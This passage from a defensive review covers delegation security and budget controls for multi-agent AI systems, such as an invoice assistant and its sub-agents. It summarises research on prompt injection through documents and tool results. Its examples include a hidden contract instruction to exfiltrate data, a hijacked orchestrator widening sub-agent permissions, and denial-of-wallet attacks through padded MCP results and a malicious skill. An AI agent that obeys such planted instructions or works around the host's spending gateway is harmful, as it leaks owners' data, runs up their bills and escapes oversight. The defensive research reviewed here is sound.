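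Software outside the agents has to calculate the intersection, because a hijacked orchestrator could otherwise grant its sub-agents any permission. The rule also requires the orchestrator's scope to cover everything its sub-agents will need, so an orchestrator that may delegate payments is a valuable target even if it has no payment tool itself.

A reviewer can test the rule by starting a task that asks only for a summary, then inserting a payment call at the finance sub-agent. If the payment goes through, the sub-agent's authority comes from its role rather than from the clerk.

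### What existing tokens record and restrict

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account on another service. Its token exchange extension lets a program trade one token for another when it needs to call another service on someone's behalf. The new token can record the whole chain of delegation. For the invoice assistant, it could show that the finance sub-agent is acting now, that the assistant acted before it, and that both are working for the clerk. Another field can restrict who may act for whom.

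Such a record would help an investigator after a bad payment, but it doesn't by itself reduce anyone's authority. Muruaga points out that token exchange does not calculate a smaller scope at each handoff, forbid dangerous combinations of permitted operations, or account for what an agent has already done. A company can configure its authorisation server to issue narrower tokens, but it must decide how narrow to make them. Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse to describe a task, but Surapani and colleagues note that a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can add details of a specific transaction.

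Macaroons, a kind of token from 2014, are closer to attenuation. Anyone holding one can add restrictions, such as an expiry time or a permitted recipient, but nobody can remove them. An orchestrator could add "supplier lookups only" to its token before passing it on. The restriction has an effect only if the receiving service can interpret it.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared nine such standards with eight requirements for safe delegation, including a traceable chain, narrower authority at each handoff and quick revocation. No standard met all eight. They also examined the defaults of three widely used kits for building agents, running test calls through LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three met any of the requirements. MCP did better because its rules tie each token to one server, but it does not narrow authority when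 one agent delegates to another.

They then built a broker that issues a new token at each handoff. The token is short-lived, narrower than the last and tied to the receiving agent's identity, and the broker checks it at every tool call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad token. This mostly confirms that the broker works as designed, because the simulation specified what each sub-agent needed. Deciding what a sub-agent needs for real work is much harder. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

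### The Agentic Principal Chain: budgets and prohibited combinations

Muruaga's APC narrows scope and also sets a delegation budget. The budget has six ceilings, on the number of handoffs, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the mixing of domains, and computing cost. These ceilings can fall but not rise as work moves down the chain.

For potential damage, the company gives each resource *r* a weight between 0 and 1, written blast(*r*). An agent can use a resource within its scope only if

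blast(*r*) ≤ *β*max − *β*consumed,

where *β*max is the ceiling and *β*consumed is the amount the chain has already used. If the ceiling is 0.8 and the chain has used 0.3, no agent in it can touch a payment account with a weight of 0.6. Creating a sub-agent doesn't help, because the sub-agent inherits the 0.3. Without that inheritance, an agent near its limit could get a fresh allowance simply by delegating. Muruaga proves from these rules that the set of resources a compromised agent can reach never grows from one handoff to the next.

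APC also records the actions agents take in a session. If the company prohibits reading a confidential document and sending an external message in the same session, APC blocks whichever action comes second. The proof that this works assumes that the company has listed every dangerous combination and that APC admits one action at a time. Defining actions too broadly can also block legitimate work. If the company's list treated every email as external, the invoice assistant could not read the inbox and then email a summary to the clerk's own manager.

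Another check compares each action with a description of the resources and actions the task permits. Whoever starts the session supplies this description in advance, so no agent can redefine the task during the session.

When Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool calls into AgentDojo runs, APC cut data theft to zero in all four of the benchmark's settings, down from between 75% and 100%. APC also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent. The comparison with the declared task reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

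These benchmarks involve little delegation, so the results mainly support APC's use of prohibited combinations and a declared task. Muruaga tested the delegation rules in 99 separate scenarios with chains two to eight levels deep. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, APC lowered utility by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another, a substantial loss for an agent that people rely on all day. APC also leaves checking the arguments of individual calls to other software, so it would not detect a wrong account number in a payment that the sub-agent was allowed to make.

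### DelegateGuard: narrowing where data may go

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) applies attenuation to the movement of data. Each agent holds a grant that states its purpose, what kinds of data it may carry, what operations it may perform, where it may send data, and how many further handoffs may follow. A sub-agent's grant must fit within its orchestrator's on every point and allow fewer further handoffs.

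In one example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a sub-agent. The orchestrator may send data to the user and to internal systems, but the sub-agent may send it only to the user. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the sub-agent to send the restrictive covenants to an outside address. DelegateGuard blocks the transfer because the address isn't among the sub-agent's permitted destinations. If a hijacked orchestrator tried to add the address to the sub-agent's grant, DelegateGuard would not create the grant.

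Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attack cases from five office workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the cases, and DelegateGuard blocked all of those actions. In a separate study of 90 longer runs, DelegateGuard cut leakage from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed every task.

Data can still leak because outsiders can see some permitted destinations. An agent that reviews public code, for example, may be allowed to post comments and could reveal an unpatched security flaw in one. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can prevent such leaks if it ignores the content and quantity of the data, and they recommend adding checks on content. DelegateGuard also depends on the first grant, which the prototype takes from a template. If that template permits too much, the system still enforces it as written.

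### Does MasDrift count against attenuation?

Xu and colleagues also tested two defences on MasDrift, and their results seem to contradict the case for attenuation. In both defences, a separate model first reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a rule for each tool. The rule states what the tool may be used for and whether the agents may use it now, only after approval, or never. One defence, Source, checks every call against these original rules. The other, Chain, passes the rules along with the work, and each handoff may tighten but not loosen them.

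| Team | Unauthorised actions: no defence, Source, Chain | Change in completion with Source | Change in completion with Chain | Required calls blocked by Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5%, 5.1%, 0.0% | +0.7 points | −6.5 points | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6%, 3.1%, 0.0% | −1.9 | −29.3 | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2%, 2.0%, 0.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2%, 5.2%, 0.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 | 32.2% |
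| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6%, 0.4%, 0.0% | −1.2 | −8.0 | 7.7% |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5%, 2.0%, 0.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 | 51.7% |

These figures cover peer networks as well as trees. They also make Source look weaker than it is, because a program approved every request for confirmation in place of a user. Xu and colleagues then rescored the same runs as if a user had refused every request. Unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% or less for every team. Completion fell by a further 5.8 points for Sol and by at most 1.1 points for the others.

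Chain prevented almost every unauthorised action, but it also blocked a lot of work that the user had asked for, apparently because of how it tightened the rules. At each handoff, a model proposed new restrictions based on the current rules, the subtask, the receiving agent's role and the tool descriptions, without seeing the user's original request. Ordinary code then made these restrictions binding on every agent further down. If the model wrongly guessed that a worker wouldn't need purchase orders, no later agent could restore access to them.

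Chain did not require agents to tighten the rules. If the model had left them unchanged at every handoff, Chain would have produced the same decision as Source on any given call. The extra refusals therefore came from the restrictions added along the way, including the cautious defaults that replaced badly formed ones, rather than from passing rules down a chain or forbidding agents to loosen them. The share of required calls that Chain blocked ranged from 7% to 55% across teams, which suggests that much depended on how well the models chose the restrictions.

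APC intersects the orchestrator's scope with a role scope, and DelegateGuard's prototype relies on templates for known workflows. Neither system has published results on MasDrift, so it is unknown how many required calls they would block there. APC's loss of utility on AgentDojo suggests they would block at least some.

MasDrift also measures the drawbacks of attenuation but not its main benefit, which is limiting the damage a hijacked sub-agent can do, because the benchmark has no hijacked agents. Under Source, every agent may do anything the user's request allows. If the clerk asks the system to summarise the invoices and pay one of them, Source would let a sub-agent that only needs to read mail make a payment call. Attenuation would remove that permission.

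The results are good evidence against letting a model improvise restrictions at each handoff, especially a model that can't see the original request, but weak evidence against attenuation itself. They also support keeping the user's request, or rules derived from it, available to every later check. An owner can do this and also narrow authority, as APC does by reducing scope at each handoff and comparing every action with a task declared at the start.

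### Revoking authority while agents are still working

A sub-agent's authority can also outlast its task. Suppose the clerk cancels a payment run. The host stops the invoice assistant, but the finance sub-agent is still waiting in a queue. When its turn comes, it has a valid token and a task to pay an invoice, and it has received no notice of the cancellation.

DelegateGuard deals with such orphaned sub-agents by invalidating every grant derived from a revoked one. Before each action, the monitor checks the agent's own grant and every grant it derives from. The finance sub-agent would therefore lose its authority as soon as the host revoked the assistant's grant, even if the host no longer had a record of the sub-agent.

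A check on delegated authority only works if it uses current information. A service that looks only at a token's signature and expiry time can't detect that the clerk cancelled the task five minutes ago. Short token lifetimes reduce this problem but don't remove it. If tokens last ten minutes and nobody renews them, an orphaned sub-agent can still act for up to ten minutes. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker combines short lifetimes with a revocation check, and in their tests it refused a token whose parent they had revoked.

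Surapani and colleagues list reasons to revoke authority besides cancellation: finished tasks, leaked credentials, poisoned memory, unusual patterns of calls, and changes to the model or prompt. They recommend suspending or retiring an agent's identity instead of deleting it, so that investigators can still trace what the agent did.

Revocation becomes harder when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share an environment. In a shared environment, no single organisation can control all the agents. If the invoice assistant passes a query to a supplier's agent, the company can revoke its own tokens, but it can't stop the supplier's agent or take back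 the information already sent. How quickly partners learn of a revocation remains an open problem, according to Surapani and colleagues.

To test revocation, the reviewer can start a payment task in a test environment, pause the finance sub-agent just before it calls the payment tool, cancel the task and then let the sub-agent continue. The payment should fail. She can repeat the test by crashing the assistant instead of cancelling the task, because a host may revoke tokens when a user presses "cancel" but not when a process crashes. She should also check whether the sub-agent stops, because it may keep retrying after it loses its authority, and the owner pays for every model call.

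## How an agent's budget is exhausted

An agent can use up its budget of tokens, calls, time or money without breaking any access rules. For example, a sub-agent can keep retrying a payment that the host refuses. The losses described below were accidents, while most of the evidence about deliberate attacks comes from researchers' experiments.

### Why long runs cost so much

As the estimate for a 50-call run showed, input costs grow faster than the number of calls because the host resends the whole conversation each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, use the same formula to show what old tool results cost. With an initial input of *P* tokens and an average result of *T* tokens, *N* calls to the model use

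*N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

input tokens. The first term is the cost of sending the initial input *N* times. The second term arises because the first tool result appears in *N* − 1 later inputs, the next result in *N* − 2, and so on. The formula leaves out the model's own output, which usually stays in the conversation too.

With an initial input of 2,000 tokens and results of 1,000 tokens, the totals are:

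| Calls | Initial input | Tool results | Total input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 45,000 | 65,000 |
| 40 | 80,000 | 780,000 | 860,000 |

A run with four times as many calls uses about 13 times as many tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's full input price, the shorter run costs $0.52 and the longer one $6.88. Caching makes rereading cheaper but doesn't change how the number of tokens grows.

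The number of tokens a tool result adds to a run also depends on when the agent receives it. If the first of 40 calls leads the agent to read a 10,000-token document, that document adds 390,000 tokens. If the agent reads it just before the last call, it adds only 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues observed the effect of padded tool results in a small document-retrieval test with GPT-5.5. In one session, only the first tool result was padded, with about 400 tokens, yet every later call had about 400 extra input tokens. In another session, every result was padded, and the excess rose from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent still found the right document both times, so the extra tokens could not be detected from its answers.

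Hosts keep old results because agents often need them. In another experiment, the researchers compared agents that kept all their old results with agents that discarded them. On tasks where each new result repeated the important facts, keeping everything cost 22% more with one provider and 36% more with another. On tasks that depended on facts from earlier results, agents that discarded them completed 2 of 12 tasks with each provider, while agents that kept them completed at least 10. Replacing old results with short summaries worked about as well as keeping them in full.

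### Input, output and repetition

To calculate the cost of a run, Zhang and colleagues multiply each call's input and output tokens by their prices and add up the results. The total can therefore rise for three reasons:

- **Growing input.** Long documents, search results and error messages add to the input of every later call.
- **Long output or reasoning.** Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Providers also charge for the reasoning a model does before it answers, even if they hide that reasoning from the user.
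- **Repeated calls.** Each extra call costs money and usually adds another result to the conversation.

These causes reinforce one another. For example, a long answer costs money once as output and then again as input to every later call. A reviewer can often tell which cause came first from the counts of input tokens, output tokens and calls in the provider's usage records.

The model chooses its next step from the state of the task, and it has no information about how much of its budget the run has used unless the host provides that information. It may therefore choose another search at step 40 for the same reason it chose one at step 4.

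### Accidental overruns

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. A financial services company had an agent that investigated anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then repeatedly tried to correct the record, making more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. That is over four calls a second, so many of them probably ran in parallel. The agent ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

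A retry loop like this uses more tokens with each attempt, because each error message adds to the input for the next one. Retries can also multiply when both the tool and the model retry. If a tool tries a paid service three times before it reports a failure, and the model calls the tool ten times, the service receives 30 requests.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns reported on GitHub between 2023 and 2026, involving 21 open-source projects. The largest overrun cost one user about $2,150. The paper adds 47 related entries, such as requests for a spending limit that a project lacked, and sorts all 110 by mechanism. Retry loops were the most common, with 27 entries, followed by costs that owners couldn't see properly, with 22. Growing input accounted for 13 entries and delegation to sub-agents for 11. These counts are rough, because two people who sorted the entries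 independently agreed only moderately on the mechanisms.

The catalogue shows that overruns keep happening, but not how common they are. Khan chose projects partly because they had reports of this kind, and searched them for words such as "budget" and "runaway". A separate check of 20 popular projects, chosen without that filter, found relevant reports in 12. Public reports also omit incidents that companies keep private, which may be why the largest loss in the catalogue is far below $50,000.

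An agent can waste money even when no tool fails. Khan mentions agents that return repeatedly to the same sub-goal because they have no rule for when to stop. The invoice assistant might search for a missing purchase order, recheck the invoice, notice that the purchase order is missing, and search again. Each step would look reasonable in the log, so a reviewer has to look for repeated sequences as well as errors.

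Sub-agents can reduce the amount of budget a task uses, or greatly increase it. Under the formula above, one agent that makes 40 calls uses 860,000 input tokens. Four sub-agents that make ten calls each use 260,000 in total, because each starts with a short conversation, though the orchestrator's own tokens add to this. The saving disappears if delegation creates more work. In the MasDrift tests, three-level trees made more than ten times as many tool calls per task as a single agent. Sub-agents that share a budget can also exceed it together if each checks the balance before the others have used any of it.

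An agent can keep overspending when its owner's token balance refills automatically. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that this happened over one weekend to Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing software company Maxio. His agent used a token wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, according to Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*. Without the automatic refill, the agent would normally have stopped when the wallet was empty.

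### Denial of wallet

An attacker can cause an overrun on purpose. Denial of wallet means making a victim pay for computation that serves no legitimate purpose. Zhang and colleagues trace the term to a 2021 paper by Kelly, Glavin and Barrett on serverless computing, although researchers had described similar abuse of cloud services at least ten years before that. In serverless computing, a cloud company runs a customer's code on demand and charges for each use. An ordinary server slows down or crashes when an attacker floods it with requests, but a serverless application can keep running because the cloud company adds capacity and bills the customer for it.

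An attacker may need only a few emails to exhaust the budget of an invoice assistant that starts a run for each one, whereas a similar attack on a serverless application usually takes many requests.

Zhang and colleagues studied a less visible route, in which an attacker gains control of what a remote tool returns after the owner has approved it. The tool's name, description and arguments stay the same, but it returns plausible, bulky results, some of which encourage the agent to ask for more. Some of these attacks use indirect prompt injection, but padding alone raises the cost of every later call. The owner's approval allowed the agent to use the tool without limiting how much text it could return or how many times the provider would charge for that text.

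The researchers don't estimate how often attackers gain control of a tool, or explain why they would use it to waste a company's tokens. Doing so earns the attacker nothing directly, so a criminal may prefer to steal data. A competitor or an extortionist might have more reason to run up the bill.

### What attacks cost in experiments

Zhang and colleagues' main dataset covers 243 runs with six families of models. The researchers had prices for 78 sessions, of which 69 were attacks and only nine were ordinary. At list prices, the median attack cost $0.715 and the most expensive cost $3.404, while the most expensive ordinary session cost $0.025. Of the 69 priced attacks, 51 cost more than $0.10.

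The gap between $3.404 and $0.025 exaggerates the effect of the attacks, because the ordinary sessions used a different task. In a separate test, the researchers gave attacked and ordinary agents matched tasks with the same number of steps, and the attacked runs cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as the ordinary ones. An attack that can't prolong a run therefore seems to add little to the cost. The main dataset supports this, since total input was closely related to the number of turns the agent took.

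The highest ratio of a session's total input to the input of its first call in the paper is 14,293. This ratio doesn't compare an attack with normal use, and even the ordinary 40-call run in the worked example above has a ratio of 430. The ratio can be very large when a run starts with a very short request and continues for a long time. It can also be small when an attack fails to keep the agent working. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the most direct attack ended within two turns in every run, and its median ratio was slightly lower than that of ordinary sessions.

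Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered MCP servers so that an agent had to make a series of long tool calls before it received the result it needed. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 output tokens per query, 658 times the 87 it wrote with an unaltered server. That much output would cost $2.29 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. Across six models and two benchmarks, the attack both lengthened the run and left the answer correct in 76–96% of cases, while agents with unaltered servers succeeded in 84–100%.

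Monitors for unsafe content flagged fewer than 3% of these runs, because the text was harmless apart from its length. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same hardware, which matters to companies that run their own models. However, the researchers used a simulator with prepared tool results and tasks that needed only one tool.

An attacker can also make the model reason for longer. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) led shopping, email and computer-operating agents to outside pages containing demanding problems. The agents wrote up to ten times as many reasoning tokens and took far longer, but were nearly as accurate as before. The tenfold figure covers only the reasoning that the researchers could see, so it may differ from the increase that a provider bills for.

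Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tested a malicious skill in a working installation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Depending on the model and the strength of the attack, the agent processed 2.74 to 16.40 times as many input tokens as it did for a comparable ordinary request. These are the results at the strongest setting:

| Model | Input tokens compared with ordinary request | Cost of ordinary request | Cost under attack | Correct answer? |
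|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.40× | $0.019 | $0.286 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.87× | $0.008 | $0.023 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.12× | $0.187 | $1.011 | No |

The costs are upper limits because they don't include discounts for cached input. An earlier version of the paper reported an increase of 6–7 times, which Zhang and colleagues quote, but the newer measurements replace that figure.

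The skill prompted the agents to produce long text, much as the altered servers in "Beyond Max Tokens" did. But the OpenClaw agents had general-purpose tools and could write short scripts to produce it. Gemini wrote only 1,273 output tokens at the strongest setting, while its input rose from 13,337 tokens to 218,697. Most of its extra cost came from rereading the conversation. This suggests that simulations can overstate how much an agent will write and still miss other costs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest bill and failed to return the right answer, so a measure that counted only completed tasks would have left out the most expensive result.

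Attackers can exhaust the memory or disk of the machine an agent runs on, as well as the agent's token budget. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues built a testing program called AgentDoS and found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents. A user could trigger these flaws through ordinary chat messages. In one agent, a 30-second time limit kept each download to about 300 megabytes, but the agent never deleted the files. An attacker could start new sessions and repeat the download until the disk was full, which would take no more than 33 files on the researchers' default 10-gigabyte disk.

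AgentDoS's results belong in a review of the host's storage and memory limits, because it did not measure token costs. The researchers gave each agent only the minimum hardware it needed, which made exhaustion easier. A larger machine would take longer to fill, but it would eventually fill if the agent never deleted anything.

### Why the multiples don't compare

The four token studies count different things and use different baselines:

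| Study | What the researchers counted | Baseline | Highest multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Total input tokens in a run | The first call in the same run | 14,293× |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per query | The same tasks with an honest server | 658× |
| Dong and Lu | Total input tokens in a run | A comparable ordinary request | 16.40× |
| Li and colleagues, *OTora* | Visible reasoning tokens | The agent without an attack | 10× |

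Clawdrain's 16.40 isn't directly comparable with the 658 from the other attack, so the gap doesn't show that Clawdrain's attack was 40 times weaker. The 16.40 is based on input tokens in a complete agent, where even an ordinary request used thousands of tokens, while the 658 is based on output tokens in a simulator, where an ordinary answer could be only a sentence or two long.

Even within one study, a higher multiple doesn't necessarily mean a larger bill. In "Beyond Max Tokens", Seed-32B wrote 85,037 output tokens under attack on one benchmark, compared with Mistral Large's 57,255. Seed-32B's multiple was lower, at about 66, because it normally wrote 1,298 tokens. Reviewers should look at the actual tokens or dollars behind any multiple.

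Most of the models tested are also old. Zhang and colleagues' main results include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, "Beyond Max Tokens" used Llama 3.3 70B and a 2024 version of Mistral Large, and the AgentDoS tests used GPT-4.1. Clawdrain used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are newer, but Google and Anthropic have since replaced them as their leading models. A current model might recognise a pointless series of calls and stop sooner. It might also persist longer, since developers train agents to finish long tasks, and current models can coordinate many more sub-agents. The published figures don't show which effect is stronger, so a reviewer needs measurements from the model and host that the owner uses.

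### Runaway bills and unfinished tasks

If the owner hasn't set a limit, an attacker can keep the agent running and increase the owner's bill. A limit protects the owner's money because the host eventually stops the agent, but an attacker can try to trigger it before the task is finished.

Suppose the invoice assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.2 and has a limit of $20 a day. A 500-kilobyte research paper costs about a dollar to read at the full input price, so an outsider could use up the day's budget by sending 20 emails, each with one such paper attached. The company would lose only $20, but the assistant would process no more invoices until the next day. If other agents shared the same limit, they would stop too.

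A budget can also stop a legitimate task just before it finishes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a fixed budget of $0.10 stopped nine of 24 ordinary tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of its ten steps, so the owner paid for nearly all the work without getting the final answer.

Stopping partway can be worse than never starting if the agent has already changed something. The invoice assistant might pay 30 of 50 invoices before its budget runs out. If a clerk then restarts the task, the assistant could pay the first 30 again unless the host or the payment service recognises the repeated requests. A reviewer should check what the agent leaves behind when it stops, and whether anyone would notice that it had stopped.

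## Setting spending limits that hold and testing them

A spending limit for the invoice assistant has to cover the whole run, and it has to be low enough to stop a runaway bill but high enough to let ordinary work finish. The most familiar setting, the maximum response length, limits the output of each call to the model but not the input or the number of calls. If the host capped every response at 1,000 tokens, 40 calls to Claude Fable 5.2 could cost at most $1.60 in output, but the 40-call run described earlier would still cost $6.88 in input.

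### Why the host has to keep the account

The model gets its running total from the host. A tool server handles only the calls to its own tools and has no record of what the provider charges for rereading their results. The provider counts tokens, but it usually can't tell whether the task needs another call. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the host track spending, since it sends every request and has both the budget and the state of the task.

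They also reported the risk of recurring charges to the maintainers of MCP's Python software development kit. The maintainers closed the report, replying that the host application is responsible for limiting how tool results return to the model's input. An owner therefore can't rely on MCP to control the bill.

### Four controls on a run

Zhang and colleagues propose four controls, which the host applies before it sends a tool result back to the model. They tested three sets of thresholds:

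| Control | What the host measures | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input size | Input tokens per session; per call | 20,000; 8,000 | 50,000; 20,000 | 200,000; 100,000 |
| Growth | Tokens added since the last call; the same number divided by the first input | 5,000; 2 | 10,000; 3 | 50,000; 10 |
| Number of calls | Tool-using turns in a row; tool calls per turn; total tool calls | 3; 2; 10 | 5; 3; 15 | 10; 5; 30 |
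| Cumulative cost | Input and output at list prices | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth check needs the most explanation. If *p*ₜ is the number of input tokens at call *t*, the growth is Δ*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁. The host stops the run if

Δ*p*ₜ > *τ*, or if Δ*p*ₜ/*p*₁ > *θ* and Δ*p*ₜ > 2,000,

where *τ* and *θ* are the two growth thresholds in the table. Suppose a tool result adds 7,000 tokens under the moderate settings. If the first input had 2,000 tokens, the ratio is 3.5 and the host stops the run. If the first input had 5,000 tokens, the ratio is 1.4 and the run continues.

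These thresholds suit short tasks. The 125,000-token research paper mentioned earlier would trip the growth check even under the relaxed settings, so an owner whose agent reads long documents would need higher thresholds.

Limits on calls also reduce the harm a hijacked agent can do. AWS says it is a common mistake to treat rate limits purely as a cost control, because such an agent can make many harmful calls before anyone intervenes.

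### What the controls stopped

Zhang and colleagues replayed the records of 41 attacks, and the controls stopped every attack under all three sets of thresholds. A recorded attacker can't react to a defence, however, so this result is only weak evidence that the controls would stop attackers who adapt.

The growth check contributed most to stopping attacks early. Without it, the other controls stopped five of the six types of attack two to four turns later, and those attacks consumed roughly 4 to 15 times as much before they stopped. The researchers then used their knowledge of the thresholds to build seven test sequences. One added 9,999 tokens per call to stay just below the growth limit of 10,000. The limit on input size stopped it at the third call, after it had cost $0.103. None of the seven cost more than $0.105, so the cost limit contained the loss even when an attack avoided the growth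 check.

In live sessions, the controls stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and the provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two. In a separate test with an MCP connection, the controls blocked all ten attack sessions and let the agent complete all 20 ordinary four-step tasks.

The moderate growth check raised false alarms in 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs, or 0.19%. Both runs began with very short inputs, which made normal growth look large. The 0.19% rate applies only to the growth check, not to all four controls. No run lasted more than eight turns.

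A fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens raised no false alarms in the same runs and stopped one recorded attack of each type. It acted later than a slightly adjusted growth check, at turn 4.67 on average instead of 2.33, and let through 26.1% of the attack's consumption instead of 5.1%. The ceiling is a respectable alternative for an owner who wants a simple limit.

### Keeping, deleting or summarising old results

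The host can also reduce the cost of a run by replacing old results in the conversation with summaries, which works much better than deleting them, as the previous section described. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries completed 11 of 12 with one provider and 10 of 12 with another. Keeping the full results cost 29% and 33% more, respectively, than summarising them.

Ordinary code wrote the summaries, so they required no extra model calls and there was no summarising model for a planted instruction to mislead. This was easy in these tasks because the facts came in a fixed format and the agent had to do things like add them up or sort them. The method would suit an invoice number and an amount, but a supplier's explanation of why an invoice is late would be harder to reduce to fixed fields. The reviewer should test whether the summaries retain limits such as "do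 not pay before Friday" as well as names and numbers.

### Stopping after the limit or reserving before it

Zhang and colleagues' cost limit works like a circuit breaker. The host totals the run's cost and stops further calls once the total passes the threshold, but it can't undo the call that crossed it. Suppose the assistant has spent $19.90 of a $20 budget and makes a call with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's full prices, that call costs $1.20 and brings the total to $21.10.

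The host can instead reserve money before each call. It works out the most the call could cost and refuses to send it if the remaining budget is too small. Khan tested both approaches with a very low limit. The program that checked its spending afterwards exceeded the limit in all 30 runs, while Khan's program, which reserved money first, refused the calls.

Reservation ties up money that the agent may not need. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost of a call. A version that learned from earlier calls reduced the median reservation to about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

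For some models, the maximum output setting doesn't limit hidden reasoning, so the host can't calculate a reliable upper bound. Khan recommends using the provider's limit on reasoning as the main control, with the host's budget as a backup.

### Bounded Autonomy

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, published in November, combine reservation with a separate budget for each subtask. Suppose the host gives the subtask of reading the week's invoices 100,000 tokens. A call then goes through four stages:

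1. Reserve: the request has 30,000 input tokens, and the response may have up to 16,000. The host sets aside 46,000 tokens, which leaves 54,000.
2. Dispatch: the host records that it is sending the request and then sends it. If the connection fails and the outcome is unknown, the 46,000 tokens stay reserved and the host doesn't simply send the request again.
3. Settle: the provider reports that the call used 33,000 tokens. The host charges that amount and returns the other 13,000, so the balance is 67,000.
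4. Release: the host checks the result and any side effects before it passes the output to the agent.

If the next request has 55,000 input tokens, the host needs to reserve 71,000. That exceeds the balance, so the host refuses the call, even though a short answer would have fitted.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes another system that uses budget reservations, but this one charges the maximum when it can't measure what a call used. That is safer than assuming the call used nothing, but a series of failed connections could use up the budget with little work done.

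#### Budgets that retries cannot renew

Before a run begins, the host in Bounded Autonomy loads a fixed plan of subtasks. The agent can change how it carries out a subtask, but it can't add one with a budget of its own. Each subtask receives its ordinary budget once, calculated as

*B* = ⌈1.02 × max(*Y*, *q*₁)⌉,

where *Y* is a high estimate of what the subtask needs, *q*₁ is the reservation for its first request, and the brackets mean rounding up. The estimate starts from the 95th percentile of demand in ordinary runs and includes a correction based on how well such estimates predicted other tasks. Restarting the agent, giving it a new name or making a new plan doesn't renew the budget.

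The next subtask opens only after the host has confirmed from the company's own records that the previous one is complete. An agent that reports having paid an invoice gets no further budget until the host has confirmed the payment.

The host sets aside 10% of the total token budget as a recovery pool for subtasks that run out of tokens, get stuck or suffer a temporary fault. All subtasks share this pool and a maximum of three recovery attempts per run. Neither a retry nor a successful recovery refills the pool. Before any retry, the host must find out whether an interrupted action took effect. This should prevent the assistant from paying an invoice twice when the first confirmation is lost.

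#### Results under attack

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer service and other tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. They compared it with an agent that had the same subtask plan but no budget controls. Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, and their token use differed by only 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the budgeted agent completed 86% and the other agent completed 83%.

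These are the Qwen results for the strongest version of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Tokens per task with budgets | Change in task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four additions of bulky text that stay in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

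The system was most useful against large tool results, where it cut token use by 77%. It saved only 5% against false errors, but those had added little to the roughly 179,000 tokens an agent used without an attack. The main weakness appeared with repeated bulky text, where the budgets saved tokens but reduced task completion from 57% to 43%. The limits might therefore help an attacker who wants to stop the work rather than increase the bill.

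Averaged over all strengths of each attack, agents with the recovery pool completed 55–64% of tasks, compared with 21–31% for agents without it. An owner who adopted the budgets but left out recovery would therefore get a much less useful agent.

#### What the guarantee depends on

The system guarantees that a run stays within its total token budget if several assumptions hold. Every model and tool call must go through the host's gateway, which makes the reservations. If the agent can find a provider key and call the model directly, the guarantee no longer applies. The provider must also enforce the maximum output and report usage accurately. The host must not have been tampered with, and the company's software must give it reliable information about completed work.

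The guarantee also covers only token counts, so an owner who needs a dollar limit has to reserve money for input and output tokens at their separate prices.

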